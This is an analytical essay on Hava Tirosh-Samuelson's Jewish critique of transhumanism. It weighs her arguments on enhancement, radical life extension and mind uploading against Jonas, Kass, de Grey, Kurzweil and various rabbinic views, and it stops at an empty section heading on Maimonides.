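# Hava Tirosh-Samuelson's Jewish assessment of human enhancement and transhumanism

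## Who Tirosh-Samuelson is and what she means by transhumanism

Hava Tirosh-Samuelson is a historian of Jewish philosophy and mysticism at Arizona State University. Since about 2007 she has also written against transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their present biological limits. She reads Judaism as welcoming technology that heals people and improves their lives, and she thinks transhumanists go wrong when they try to abolish ageing, death and the human body. This principle is harder to apply in particular cases, because the same gene therapy might be used to cure a child's disease or as part of a programme to end old age.

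### Her work

Tirosh-Samuelson wrote her doctorate (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 1978) and her first book about David ben Judah Messer Leon, a rabbi and philosopher of Renaissance Italy. According to Arizona State University's profile, *Hava Samuelson*, she taught at Hebrew Union College, Columbia, Emory and Indiana before moving to Arizona in 1999. She holds a chair in modern Judaism there and directs Jewish Studies.

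Two of her older interests recur in her writing on transhumanism. One is happiness, the subject of her book *Happiness in Premodern Judaism* (2003). Aristotle, and the medieval Jewish thinkers who adopted much of his philosophy, understood happiness as flourishing, a whole life lived well and in keeping with human nature, which required virtue. By the nineteenth century, Jeremy Bentham and the other utilitarians had defined it in terms of pleasure and pain. Tirosh-Samuelson thinks transhumanists inherited the later idea, and that this is why they can imagine engineers manufacturing happiness. The other interest is ecology. She edited *Judaism and Ecology* (2002) and wrote *Religion and Environment* (2020), and she tends to discuss the human body much as an ecologist might, as one organism among others that grow, age and die.

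Tirosh-Samuelson's work on transhumanism itself began in earnest in 2006, with a grant for a project called "Facing the Challenges of Transhumanism". The Templeton Research Lectures, a programme on science and religion, funded the project through the Metanexus Institute. Its fellows included the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and, a year later, Braden Allenby and Daniel Sarewitz, who write on technology and society. Much of the science in her essays comes from these colleagues. Other Templeton-funded projects followed, including one on "the transhumanist imagination" (2012–2014) that she led with J. Benjamin Hurlbut.

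Her main texts on the subject, in order:

- *The Immorality of Immortality*, in Religion Dispatches (2008). She sets out three principles of Jewish bioethics and turns them on radical life extension (postponing ageing and death indefinitely in a living body) and mind uploading (copying the contents of a brain to a computer so that the person supposedly lives on).
- *H-: Engaging Transhumanism*, from Metanexus. This longer essay reuses much of the 2008 text and adds a history of the movement, a critique of its idea of happiness and a discussion of the philosopher Hans Jonas. Tirosh-Samuelson's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a German version in 2010 and the printed English chapter in 2011.
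- *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. She argues that transhumanism functions as a religion.
- *In Pursuit of Perfection* (2018), in the journal *Theology and Science*. Her target is the transhumanist idea of a perfected human being, and the article drew two published replies the same year.
- *The Paradoxes of Transhumanism* (2021), in the German journal *Theologische Literaturzeitung*. Here she makes the charge of techno-idolatry, her term for venerating human-made technology, and its makers, as a source of salvation.
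- "The Transhumanist Pied Pipers" (2022), a book chapter. She warns against false messianism, the belief that a person, movement or invention is bringing the promised redemption when it is not.
- A statement on AI, which the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters published in *Debating AI, Post-Humanity, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson* (2026). She extends her criticism to AI, which she regards as transhumanism's major accomplishment, and asks for careful regulation.

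### From Huxley to Kurzweil

Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist, coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957 for an outlook he had earlier called evolutionary humanism. He thought humanity should take charge of its own evolution and realise the possibilities of its nature, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Later transhumanists, by contrast, often hope for a successor that is no longer human. In the 2012 article Tirosh-Samuelson acknowledges that Huxley and the present movement differ significantly, but she treats his work as foundational because he urged people to steer evolution on purpose and presented this as a kind of faith. He had already published the book *Religion without Revelation* in 1927.

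The ideas are older than the word. In the 1920s two of Huxley's friends, the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane and the crystallographer J.D. Bernal, were already writing about remaking the human body. Haldane called the "biological inventor", in effect the genetic engineer, the most romantic figure of the age. Bernal expected a "mechanical man" who would mark a break in organic evolution, and he hoped that science would take over the place of religion in society. Both men joined the Communist Party. (The 2008 essay lists the novelist Aldous Huxley beside them where her later texts have his brother Julian, which looks like a slip.)

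Tirosh-Samuelson emphasizes that transhumanism inherited eugenics from this circle. Haldane gave eugenics a large role in his ideal society, though he criticized eugenicists who did not know their genetics, and Huxley presided over the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1964, long after Nazi crimes had discredited the cause. She writes that the enhancement project has much in common with the older movement, "whether transhumanists like it or not". The historical comparison is fair, but it proves less than it suggests. H.G. Wells and others of that generation imagined a benevolent elite of scientists redesigning society from above, and she acknowledges that the war destroyed the appeal of centrally imposed visions like this. The later transhumanists she quotes include self-direction and an open society among their principles. They share the older movement's ambition to improve the species, but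 a critic would have to show separately that they share its coercion.

Tirosh-Samuelson traces transhumanism between the war and the 1980s through cybernetics, much science fiction, and the futurist F.M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030 after the year he would turn 100. He used "transhuman" for people whose behavior already helps bring about a posthuman future. The posthuman is the being, partly or wholly machine, that transhumanists expect or hope will succeed present humanity.

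The philosopher Max More then turned the scattered ideas into a doctrine, the "Principles of Extropy", in which present-day humans are a transitional stage between their animal ancestors and the posthuman. In 1998 Nick Bostrom and David Pearce, also philosophers, founded the World Transhumanist Association. To show what the movement has in common, Tirosh-Samuelson quotes Bostrom's description of human nature as "a half baked beginning that we can learn to remold". Ray Kurzweil, whom she calls the movement's leading visionary, goes furthest. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he describes scanning a brain, capturing its salient details and running them on a more powerful machine, which he expects to be possible around the late 2030s. She argues most with Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for a "war on aging".

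Tirosh-Samuelson put the transhumanist movement's worldwide membership at about 5,000 in 2012, and the Metanexus essay describes the movement as marginal. She takes it seriously partly because of money. Officials at the US National Science Foundation were promoting the merger of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was interested in joining humans to machines. She says transhumanists and their critics are arguing about funding as much as about a vision of humanity. She also thinks films, video games and technology companies' products spread transhumanist ideas to people who have never heard of the movement.

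### Two strands, one project

The 2012 article divides transhumanism into two strands. Transhumanists in the first want human enhancement now, which means raising human capacities above the normal range through gene manipulation, embryo selection, drugs, neural interfaces or wearable computers. Tirosh-Samuelson calls this strand straightforwardly secular, a continuation of nineteenth-century naturalism and utilitarianism. Those in the second look forward to people uploading their minds into machines. She finds this strand full of religion, with an apocalyptic mood and an eschatology, a teaching about the final state of humanity and the world.

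Tirosh-Samuelson classifies radical life extension in two ways. In 2008 she paired it with uploading as the two features that capture the movement's "core vision". In 2012 she placed it under enhancement, as something that drugs and gene therapies might eventually bring about. She sees enhancement and posthumanity as stages of one process, so the two classifications don't really conflict. Enhancement produces the transhuman, who is still recognisably human, and the transhuman prepares the way for the posthuman. On this view, a person who promotes the early stages also helps bring about the later ones.

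That is one reason to judge the strands together. She gives another in the Religion Dispatches essay, arguing that life extension and uploading share "a deep disdain for human embodiment" and a wish to engineer humanity out of its embodied condition.

The picture of a road suits More and Kurzweil, who openly support the whole journey, much better than it suits someone who wants a drug for better memory and has no further plans. Tirosh-Samuelson recognises this difficulty, since she cites with approval the theologian Philip Hefner's distinction between "upper-case Transhumanism", the grand scenarios for transforming the species, and "lower-case transhumanism", the everyday use of biotechnology to improve on nature. She also reports Tooby's view that transhumanism is hard to criticise where it only continues the old commitment to progress and the relief of suffering. The charge of disdain for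 the body is difficult to apply to life extension, whose supporters want to keep their bodies. She concedes that the two projects approach embodiment very differently.

Michael Sherbert, a scholar of religion, quotes Tirosh-Samuelson's 2018 admission that transhumanism is so diverse and changeable that "it is hard to generalize about it" in *Transhumanism, Religion, and Techno-Idolatry* (2025). By his account, she accepts that critics may be imposing unity on the movement, but considers this necessary because its cultural significance would otherwise be missed. Arvin Gouw, a medical researcher who describes her as in many ways his teacher, complained in the 2026 debate that she conflates AI, enhancement, transhumanism and posthumanism.

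Her defence is reasonable for a cultural historian, who has to be able to discuss a movement as a whole, but it is less helpful for judging a particular technology. An objection to uploading does not automatically count against a memory drug or a neural implant, even if some people hope that one will lead to the other.

### What authority she claims

In the interview *Religious Transhumanism 6. Jewish?* (Patheos, 2023), Peters asked Tirosh-Samuelson for "the Jewish vision for the future of the human species". She declined to give one, answering that Judaism is too diverse to generalise about and has always encouraged disagreement. She offered "my understanding of the tradition rather than the Judaic view", and said other Jews might be more open to transhumanism than she is. Peters ran the conversation under the heading "Jewish Transhumanism? No!", although her answer had left the question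 open for other Jews.

She does think one point is clear across the rabbinic tradition: the covenant between God and humanity, however Jews have interpreted it, presupposes that human beings with bodies continue to exist. Much of her case depends on that claim. Some of her earlier statements sound more sweeping. In 2008, for example, she wrote that "from the vantage point of Judaism" the indefinite postponement of death is the highest form of human hubris. It seems right to read such statements with the later disclaimer in mind.

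She is also modest about the science, saying that she is no specialist in ageing and cannot judge whether de Grey's biology is sound. Her objections therefore concern the purpose of his programme. She even allows that her dislike of futurism may be a matter of taste or a failure of imagination. Her authority is that of a historian who knows what Maimonides and his critics wrote, and of a committed Jew ("by birth and by choice", as she puts it) who thinks their arguments still bear on the present.

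Among modern thinkers, she relies most on Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-Jewish philosopher and early critic of modern technology. Jonas warned against treating the human being as an object of design and saw mortality as a blessing as well as a burden. She ran a Templeton-funded project on him in 2005–2006, just before the transhumanism grant, and co-edited *The Legacy of Hans Jonas* (2008). He matters to her because he had already explained, using philosophy rather than a rabbinic ruling, why a finite life might be worth defending against people who offer to improve it without limit.

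Drawing on Jonas and the older Jewish sources, she asks much the same questions about any technology. She asks whether it heals, as research on Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease may, and whether it respects the finite body or treats ageing and death as faults for engineers to remove. She also asks whether its makers or admirers promise salvation through it. The answers can conflict. In her 2026 statement she says that AI has worked in a life-affirming way in medicine, but in the same paragraph she declares that she opposes it.

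## Judging whether a technology heals and improves life

Tirosh-Samuelson thinks that in most of medicine, Jews can easily say whether a technology heals. In her Religion Dispatches essay, she gives three principles that guide them: God created human beings in the divine image; the human body belongs to God, and each person is responsible for caring for their own; and humans are God's partners, obligated to improve the world God made.

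### What the three principles permit and forbid

Tirosh-Samuelson writes that Jews have often read the verse about humans being made in God's image (Genesis 1:26) as support for an active stance toward the world, rather than as a reason to leave human beings as they are. But people are not God and do not know everything, so they may harm themselves, their neighbours or the rest of creation while trying to improve it. This warning calls for care but does not rule out any particular technology.

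God's ownership of the body similarly both limits and requires intervention. A person who holds a body in trust may not treat it as raw material, but must keep it in repair. Tirosh-Samuelson therefore derives a duty to develop and use any therapy that helps, with the physician acting as God's agent. She adds that God sets conditions as owner, but the only one she names is pikuach nefesh, the duty in Jewish law to preserve human life, which overrides most other commandments. That condition favors more medicine, and she leaves readers to work out what God would forbid. They can easily infer a ban on self-harm, but it is much harder to judge a change that keeps a healthy body healthy while making it different, because ownership alone doesn't settle whether God would object to an improvement.

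Partnership in creation obliges people to act, but Jewish law supplies the values and norms for improving the world. Tirosh-Samuelson gives science a subordinate role, though she accepts it as the modern authority on the natural world and thinks it can solve legal problems and even ease legal restrictions. Knowing what a gene does is not enough reason to change it, so every proposed therapy must also pass a moral test. Many secular ethicists would agree, but her position is specifically Jewish because she takes the values for that test from Jewish law.

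### Why Jews accepted so much

Tirosh-Samuelson notes that many Christians have felt deep anxiety about stem-cell research, assisted reproduction and cloning, while Jews across the religious spectrum have embraced new work in the life sciences. She explained this more fully ten years later in an essay on climate engineering for *Playing God?* (Clingerman, Gardner and colleagues, 2018), a multi-faith volume from the environmental group GreenFaith. Jewish writers justify medical technology by a mandate to heal, which they find in Exodus 21:19. They also value biotechnology because it can generate and sustain life, which is why they have paid so much attention to assisted reproduction. Christians often argue about whether scientists are "playing God", but according to Tirosh-Samuelson the phrase is absent from Jewish public discussion of biomedicine because Jews already regard the human being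 as God's partner.

The status of the embryo also matters, and her three principles don't cover it. Fred Rosner, an Orthodox bioethicist quoted in Crane's *If I Only Had Three Eyes!* (2017), holds that a fertilised egg outside the womb is not a person, and that doctors may intervene on it to treat, cure or prevent disease. The British Orthodox rabbi Jonathan Sacks was more guarded. The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Ethical issues at the start of life* describes the embryo as a potentiality, which means it is not yet a person but also not an object to be used. Part of the disagreement is about who counts as a patient, since a Christian who believes that a person exists from conception could accept the whole duty to heal and still refuse research that destroys embryos.

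Tirosh-Samuelson uses the phrase tikkun olam, repair of the world, in 2018 but not in her 2008 essay, where she writes only of improving the world. She reports in 2018 that Jewish bioethicists have welcomed genetic engineering and even human cloning as permissible under tikkun olam, though in need of regulation. She doesn't say whether she would go as far. In her own view, the repair never ends. The world is good but imperfect, people go on sinning and making mistakes, and redemption remains an ideal.

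The phrase doesn't settle every case. In the same essay, Tirosh-Samuelson asks whether large-scale engineering of the climate could count as tikkun olam. It might be repair, or it might be the kind of hubris that humility and self-control are meant to restrain, and it could harm life as much as save it. She declines to give a Jewish ruling, because Jewish reasoning proceeds case by case and nobody can know the result in advance. But she personally opposes it, "for the same reasons that I critique transhumanism". Medicine was easier to accept partly because doctors act directly on bodies that need healing.

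### Where acceptance weakens

Much of her hesitation about genetics comes from Jonas. In 1968, Jonas published an essay in the journal of America's Reform rabbis that was among the first on the challenge biotechnology posed to Jewish ethics, according to Mosaic's *The Challenge of Modern Biology to Biblical Morality* (2016). Tirosh-Samuelson sets out his objections in the Metanexus essay and says they resonate deeply with her.

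Jonas thought many of the goals people might pursue through genetic engineering were frivolous, such as better looks or a better chance of social success. He worried more about germline changes, which pass to all later generations. Here he argued entirely from consequences, because such changes are irreversible and their effects reach very far. He also thought that, in practice, nobody could draw a line between therapy and the enhancement of traits, or stop people from inventing entirely new human forms.

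He also distinguished negative eugenics, the removal of genes that cause disease, from positive eugenics, the attempt to raise human performance, and he had doubts about both. He argued that we have no standard for telling the normal from the pathological. Eliminating "bad" genes from the whole population would also reduce the variety that the species needs to adapt, and we don't know what apparently useless genes do. Supporters of positive eugenics also can't appeal to nature to justify it, because they want to surpass nature.

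The point about standards also weakens Tirosh-Samuelson's approval of medicine, which depends on being able to say that an intervention heals. If nobody can say what is normal, it is as hard to say that one intervention heals as it is to object that another goes beyond the normal. The argument about variety serves her better, since a doctor who treats one sick child eliminates nothing from the gene pool.

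Tirosh-Samuelson turns to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby for a scientific case against redesigning people. They hold that natural selection gave the human mind specialised mechanisms for particular tasks of survival and reproduction. Cosmides objects to germline engineering because it would alter these mechanisms, and scientists might produce people of greater than human intelligence without knowing what else they had changed. Tooby wants researchers to map the mind's programs before anyone tries to improve them, since, he says, we don't yet know even what it means to have a thought.

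Tirosh-Samuelson notes that a transhumanist would ask why, if humanity evolved, we should freeze the process now. She replies that evolutionary psychologists don't deny that the species can change over a very long time, but object to fast, deliberate tinkering with the results of a slow process. Her reply answers the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that evolved human nature deserves protection. Tooby himself warns against confusing evolution with progress. He calls evolution capricious and cruel, and counts infanticide among its products. Her reply still supports a sensible rule against altering a system one doesn't understand. That rule is a strong reason to leave the germline alone for now, but it will weaken as the mapping Tooby recommends goes forward.

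### Improvement without perfection

In the Patheos interview she is more favorable to enhancement than one would expect from these arguments. She has no doubt that technologies have improved human life physically, emotionally and cognitively, and she expects further benefits. Her approval therefore extends beyond curing disease, at least in principle. She disagrees with transhumanists about perfection.

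She says people do not and never could agree on what perfection is, because each culture forms its own idea of it. She also calls perfection "asymptotic", meaning that people can keep approaching it, and it gives their lives direction, but nobody attains it while alive. Above all, she thinks perfection is a matter of relationships, which she describes in the philosopher Martin Buber's terms. In an I-Thou relation, one person meets another as a whole person, whereas in an I-It relation the other becomes a thing to use or examine. Becoming perfect would mean sustaining I-Thou relations over time. People manage this only for a while, since an I-Thou relation "too quickly turns into I-It", and the effort involves virtue, emotional work and a good deal of disappointment.

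She contrasts this with a transhumanist perfection that she calls static and instrumental, but this description fits some transhumanists badly. She reports that Max More's principles include "perpetual progress" and that he looks forward to health that is better than "perfect", so his goal also keeps moving further away. She is more convincing when she says that machine-like improvement leaves out most of what matters between people. A drug that sharpens someone's memory may leave them as kind or as selfish as before. That is a good reason not to call the drug a step toward perfection, but hardly a reason to forbid it.

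### Three cases

A treatment for Alzheimer's disease is the easiest case to judge, and Tirosh-Samuelson has judged it herself. She calls longevity research "very beneficial" insofar as it relieves the suffering that Alzheimer's and Parkinson's cause, although she rejects the larger aim of many who promote it. All three principles support such a treatment. The body that God entrusted to the patient is failing, and the doctor who helps is acting as God's partner should.

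For an implant that restores movement, her approval is an inference, though a fairly safe one. She mentions in the Metanexus essay that neural implants already treat people with Parkinson's disease, and she raises no objection. What makes her uneasy is the prospect of implants that stimulate the brain to produce or suppress particular emotions. Art and philosophy, she thinks, would have been impossible without insecurity, anxiety and uncertainty, and people who felt pleasant sensations all the time would lose a source of creativity. The same kind of device might thus pass or fail depending on its use. (Arvin Gouw's charge that she runs different technologies together has little force against this passage.)

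An implant for severe depression would fall somewhere between those uses. She objects to engineering constant pleasure, which a person too depressed to get out of bed isn't asking for, so the duty to heal ought to cover the device. But she doesn't make this distinction, and in the same essay she scorns the idea that a pill can relieve unhappiness.

Editing an embryo for higher intelligence would probably fail Tirosh-Samuelson's test of whether a technology heals and improves life, though this too is an inference. The edit would heal nobody, and the child would pass it on. Jonas would have called it frivolous if the parents wanted it for social success, and Cosmides's warning about unknown side effects applies directly. The idea of partnership in creation and Tirosh-Samuelson's own acceptance of cognitive improvement both count in favor of the edit. She would probably still decide against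 it because the change is permanent, whereas an adult can stop taking a drug.

Other Jewish writers are divided. Crane examines rabbinic texts about people who wish for three eyes or three legs. One of them, the third-century commentary *Sifre Devarim*, treats the wish itself as an insult to God, whose works are perfect, and Crane applies the same reasoning to the wish for a higher IQ. He reads *Genesis Rabbah*, a somewhat later collection, as permitting people to imagine such changes but not to pursue them. He concludes that people should rebuild bodies genetically only when they are certain they are "fixing something broken". Sacks likewise drew a line between therapeutic and eugenic intervention.

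Reform rabbis have been more permissive. In a responsum, a written answer to a question of Jewish law, the Central Conference of American Rabbis denied that Jewish tradition requires people to regard existing genetic structures as sacred and inviolate. Lewis Solomon goes further in *The Quest for Designer Children*, arguing that genetic enhancement does not threaten human dignity. He is answering critics who fear that parents would restrict their children's freedom or that children would become commodities.

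### Navon's unfinished creation

The permissive side also has old sources. Mois Navon, in *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)*, begins with the verse in which God rests from the work that, in literal Hebrew, God "created to do". Rabbinic commentators took this to mean that God left the world unfinished so that people could complete it, and Navon thinks they do so through technology. He retells an exchange in which Turnus Rufus, a Roman governor, asks Rabbi Akiva whether God's works or human works are better. Akiva answers that human works are, comparing bread with wheat and garments with flax. He adds that the human body also needs completing, by circumcision. This is hard to reconcile with the texts about three eyes, in which God had already finished the body.

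Navon also sets limits on technology. God stopped the builders of Babel because they sought to aggrandise themselves, not because they used bricks, and on the Sabbath people give up all creative work. Nachmanides, a thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, read the command to subdue the earth as a demand for digging and mining, but he also wrote that a person who mixes species behaves as if God had not completely perfected the world. Contemporary Orthodox writers disagree about how broadly that second remark applies. J. David Bleich confines it to the interbreeding of species and would otherwise allow what the Torah does not forbid, subject to prudence and the duty not to harm others. Yuval Cherlow takes it as a general warning that human beings must not become creators, and he would prohibit genetic testing to choose a child's sex. Navon also mentions disputes over IVF and cloning, and some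 past debate about "playing God", so Tirosh-Samuelson somewhat overstates Jewish agreement on biomedicine.

Tirosh-Samuelson and Navon agree about partnership, the high standing of medicine, and the need for law and ethics to guide invention. But Navon expects creation to reach completion, with the help of technology if people use it ethically, while Tirosh-Samuelson thinks the work of repair never ends. Her view is safer in one respect, because nobody can use it to excuse a present harm by promising that the world will soon be complete. But if the world always needs more repair, she has no obvious point at which to say that work on the body should stop.

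Tirosh-Samuelson's principles settle the clear cases. Crane, who thinks therapy and enhancement differ only in degree, observes that people readily count Tay-Sachs, a fatal genetic condition, as a disease but dispute whether deafness, dwarfism or albinism is one. The duty to heal is enough to settle the case of Tay-Sachs, but someone must first decide whether deafness is an illness, and the principles of the image of God, God's ownership of the body and partnership in creation don't answer that question. The baseline for judging a technology also changes. Tirosh-Samuelson reports Daniel Sarewitz's observation that people compare a new technology with the technology they already have, never with having none. Tooby counts writing and antibiotics among the things that have already augmented everyone.

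Rabbis decide one case at a time, so she could reply that Jewish law has never needed a general rule for judging technologies. But the answer may then depend on which rabbi is asked. Bleich and Cherlow start from the same passage of Nachmanides, yet they might give different answers to a couple who wanted to choose their child's sex.

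## Judging radical life extension and mind uploading

Tirosh-Samuelson leaves room for doubt about many enhancements, but she rejects radical life extension and mind uploading outright. She makes about six arguments against life extension, most of which a nonreligious reader could accept. Her case against uploading relies more on Jewish teachings about deeds, the body and the resurrection of the dead.

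### De Grey and the vintage car

On life extension, her main opponent is Aubrey de Grey, who thinks ageing consists of damage that doctors could keep repairing. In a 2007 debate he argued that people have a duty to "fight aging to the death", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. In the Metanexus essay, Tirosh-Samuelson goes through the main proposals of his programme, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence. Free radicals gradually damage the few genes in mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy. De Grey would put backup copies of these genes in the cell's nucleus, where they would be safer. He would also turn the immune system against worn-out cells that collect in places like the joints, vaccinate people against the waste that builds up outside cells, and search soil bacteria for enzymes that digest what the body can't. None of this would make anyone immortal, because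 someone who had every treatment on time could still drown or catch a new virus.

De Grey compares the body to a vintage car, which can run for decades longer than its designers expected with regular maintenance. Tirosh-Samuelson thinks this comparison reflects the approach of an engineer fixing a mechanical problem, not a doctor healing a person. She replies that human beings are organisms, and that organisms are born, mature, age and die because they are alive. This is a fair criticism of de Grey's picture of human beings, but it has less force against the repairs he proposes. Surgeons replace hips and heart valves without thinking of their patients as machines. Infection also comes with being alive, but that is no reason to leave it untreated. Also, not all organisms age in the way she supposes. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows hardly any sign of aging in the laboratory.

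She is also "not convinced" that ageing is a disease, although she accepts that it makes people more susceptible to diseases. Wohns (2025), in *Should Aging Be Treated?*, observes that anti-ageing, long the business of sellers of dubious products, has become a legitimate focus of medical science. Whether ageing is called a disease may matter less than either side supposes. High blood pressure does much of its harm by making strokes and heart attacks more likely, and doctors treat it for that reason, while ageing, by her own description, harms people in much the same way.

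Her approval of research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's therefore concedes much to de Grey. The protein plaques that form in the brains of people with Alzheimer's are waste outside cells, so a vaccine that cleared them would treat dementia and also carry out part of his programme. She could consistently accept his proposals one at a time, as each proved useful against some disease, and still reject the aim of postponing death indefinitely. But her objection applies much more easily to the people who promote the programme than to treatment in a clinic, where a patient of 80 who takes the vaccine may have no opinion about living to 500 and the doctor has no reason to ask.

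### What finitude is good for

Tirosh-Samuelson also argues that ageing has benefits. As people grow frail, they can acquire compassion, acceptance and the ability to forgive, which she thinks are hard to learn for anyone who equates the good life with having fun. Advocates of longer life reply that extra years would bring more wisdom. In HuffPost's *Why Christians Should Support Radical Life Extension*, a Christian advocate expects people to come to see ageing as an "unmitigated opportunity to gain wisdom and experience". To answer this, Tirosh-Samuelson has to say that physical decline teaches something that time alone does not. No doubt it sometimes does, but people also learn compassion by nursing sick children, and nobody would prolong a childhood illness for that reason.

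Tirosh-Samuelson says that people who know their time is limited choose differently and live less superficially. Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, makes the same case at greater length in *L'Chaim and Its Limits*, a First Things article adapted from a lecture he gave in Jerusalem in 2000. Kass is Jewish and addresses Jews, but he argues this part from "natural reason". He doubts that professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25 percent more games, or that anyone who had run Microsoft for 25 years would know what to do for the next fifteen. He considers Homer's immortal gods frivolous spectators of mortal lives, and adds that only mortals can give up their lives for someone else.

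Kass allows exceptions. He says a strong desire to understand needs no deadline, and the best friendships may be able to grow indefinitely. He thinks such cases are rare, but they pose a problem for a Jewish version of the argument because rabbinic Judaism ranks study among the highest human activities. It is also unclear how near death must be to have the effect he wants. For a healthy twenty-year-old, death is already some sixty years away, which is too distant to give many people a sense of urgency.

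Tirosh-Samuelson then asks what people would live for if they lived 150 or 500 years. She suspects they would have more entertainment, wars and boredom. She considers the objection that being alive is a blessing and needs no further purpose, and calls it "well taken". But she answers that so many people in rich countries already live without a purpose that she doesn't want to prolong their condition. That reasoning would equally justify withholding antibiotics from a bored man of 40. Her complaint is about how people live now, and more time might make that worse or let them improve it.

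Religious Jews also have an answer to her question. Solomon quotes the Modern Orthodox rabbi Barry Freundel, who says every added hour brings the possibility of good deeds and repentance. This should appeal to Tirosh-Samuelson, who thinks commitment to a task can ennoble a whole life.

### Jonas and the next generation

Jonas called mortality a burden because living things are always at risk of dying and must keep working to stay alive. He also called it a blessing, because a being that could never lose its existence would have no reason to affirm it. He therefore saw mortality as the "narrow gate" through which value enters an otherwise indifferent universe. Jonas explains well why vulnerability matters, but people would be vulnerable even if they didn't age. Someone with perfectly maintained cells could still die in an accident and would have a great deal to lose.

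His argument about birth is harder to answer. He held that life needs mortality as the counterpart of natality, the arrival of new people who bring novelty and freedom. Kass agrees. He thinks most people stop seeing the world with fresh eyes after a while, even in good health, and he calls the wish to prolong youth indefinitely "in principle hostile to children", who will take their parents' place. Ziring (2025), in *The Ani Ma’amin of Anti-Aging*, likewise remarks that ageing and death make room for new generations, but he raises this as a question for Jewish law and gives no verdict.

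In the Patheos interview, Tirosh-Samuelson added that the Earth can barely sustain the people already on it. The advocate in HuffPost regards overpopulation as one more challenge to tackle as it arises. That is a fair reply to the worry about crowding, since birth rates could fall far enough to keep the population steady. But there would then be few new people, which is what Jonas feared, so advocates would find it much harder to answer both objections together than either one alone.

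Together, these two points make the best of her arguments that need no Jewish premise, and the commandment to be fruitful and multiply strengthens them for Jews. But they concern whole populations over a long time. They give nobody a reason to refuse treatment to a particular old woman, and they hardly apply to a gain of ten or twenty years. Kass can find no principle for deciding how many extra years would be reasonable. From this he concludes that people who ask for a few more really want never to die, but without such a principle, he also has difficulty saying where doctors should stop.

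### Saving a life at 150

The charge of rebellion is different, because it requires belief in a God who made human beings finite and meant them to stay so. Genesis offers some support, since God expels Adam from Eden so that he cannot eat from the tree of life and live forever. The Conservative rabbi Elliot Dorff (2009), in *Becoming Yet More Like God*, opens his discussion of radical life extension with that passage. But the Torah gives Adam a life of 930 years, as Dorff has pointed out (according to Atlanta Jewish Times' *The Jewish View of Life Extension*), so 500 years is not excessive by that standard.

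Some medieval authorities thought human finitude was temporary. Saadia Gaon, Nachmanides and Abraham Bibago expected physical immortality to follow the resurrection, according to Longevity History's *Longevity and the Jewish tradition*, which favors longer life. If they were right, unending bodily life is part of what God intends for people. Tirosh-Samuelson could reasonably reply that only God may grant such a life. But she regards doctors as God's agents in medicine, so she would have to explain why people who extend life indefinitely would not be God's agents too.

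Pikuach nefesh, the duty to save life, makes the difficulty practical. Jews must break the Sabbath to save a man of 80 who has pneumonia, and they would have to do the same if medicine had kept him alive to 150. Tirosh-Samuelson names no age at which the duty ends. Kass looks for limits elsewhere in the law, noting that Jews must accept death rather than commit idolatry, murder or sexual immorality, and that they violate one Sabbath so that the patient can observe many more. He is right that Jewish law puts some goods above life, but living to 150 violates none of these prohibitions, and a patient who lived longer could observe more Sabbaths.

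A rabbi might more plausibly distinguish between rescuing someone who is in danger now and paying for research that could save unknown people later. On that view, communities would have no duty to fund de Grey's research. But once his treatments existed, doctors could not use the distinction to justify withholding them.

Freundel accepts the consequence, calling any increase in the length of life a positive and seeing no difference between achieving it through genetic manipulation and through surgery. Kass recalls a professor at a leading rabbinical seminary telling a conference in March 2000 that Judaism would only welcome the biomedical pursuit of immortality. Kass also reports that Jewish commentators in American debates "nearly always" favoured more life.

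The Orthodox writer Shlomo Zuckier argued in Tradition Online (2025) that medical life extension fits the views of Rabbi Joseph Soloveitchik, an influential twentieth-century thinker who, on Zuckier's account, hoped to reduce suffering and bring redemption closer. In an abstract for the bioethics centre CBHD, Tirosh-Samuelson had named Soloveitchik, along with Jonas, as one of the few Jewish thinkers critical of contemporary technology. Soloveitchik may have been wary of technology and still wanted people to live longer. Tirosh-Samuelson says other Jews might be more open to transhumanism than she is, but this understates how many already favour extending life.

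### Kurzweil's patterns

Ray Kurzweil hopes to avoid death through either radical life extension or mind uploading. According to First Things' *Aging and the Quest for Immortality*, at seventy-seven he was taking more than eighty pills a day to stay alive until medicine can add years to people's lives as fast as the years pass. Uploading would then free him from biology altogether. He predicts that uploaded people will live on the Web and project bodies whenever they want, either as holograms or as physical swarms of tiny robots. He calls this transcendence "through the power of patterns", because a mind's pattern could outlast the material that carried it. He concedes that information doesn't last forever, and that it lasts only while it remains relevant and accessible. Tirosh-Samuelson cites the theologian Noreen Herzfeld's observation that eternity, in this vision, means only a very long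 time.

Researchers have made some progress with much smaller brains. In *Uploading Yourself to the Cloud*, Hughes and Eisikovits cite a simulation of a fruit fly's brain connections, which its makers joined to a virtual body to simulate walking and grooming. A human brain has several hundred thousand times as many neurons. Tirosh-Samuelson doubts that uploading is feasible, but she mainly objects that it is incoherent and that nobody should want it, so her case doesn't depend on whether Kurzweil's date is right.

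One of her objections to mind uploading comes from the thirteenth century, when critics of Maimonides, the philosopher and legal authority who had died in 1204, protested that Jewish life consists of more than thinking. People also act and deal with one another, which requires a body, and God rewards the deeds of the "ensouled body". This is a good reason for a Jew not to want to exist as pure software, although Kurzweil could answer that his robot bodies could also perform deeds such as visiting the sick. But it is also a reason to want more years in the body one has, which counts against Tirosh-Samuelson's position on life extension. Freundel's case for longer life rests on much the same view of deeds.

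She also appeals to the doctrine that God will resurrect people with bodies. Anyone who accepts this doctrine cannot regard the body as a mere container for the person. *Resurrecting Resurrection* (2025) recounts that the doctrine has such high standing that the Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, denies a share in the world to come to anyone who says that resurrection is not from the Torah.

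### Maimonides and the immortal intellect

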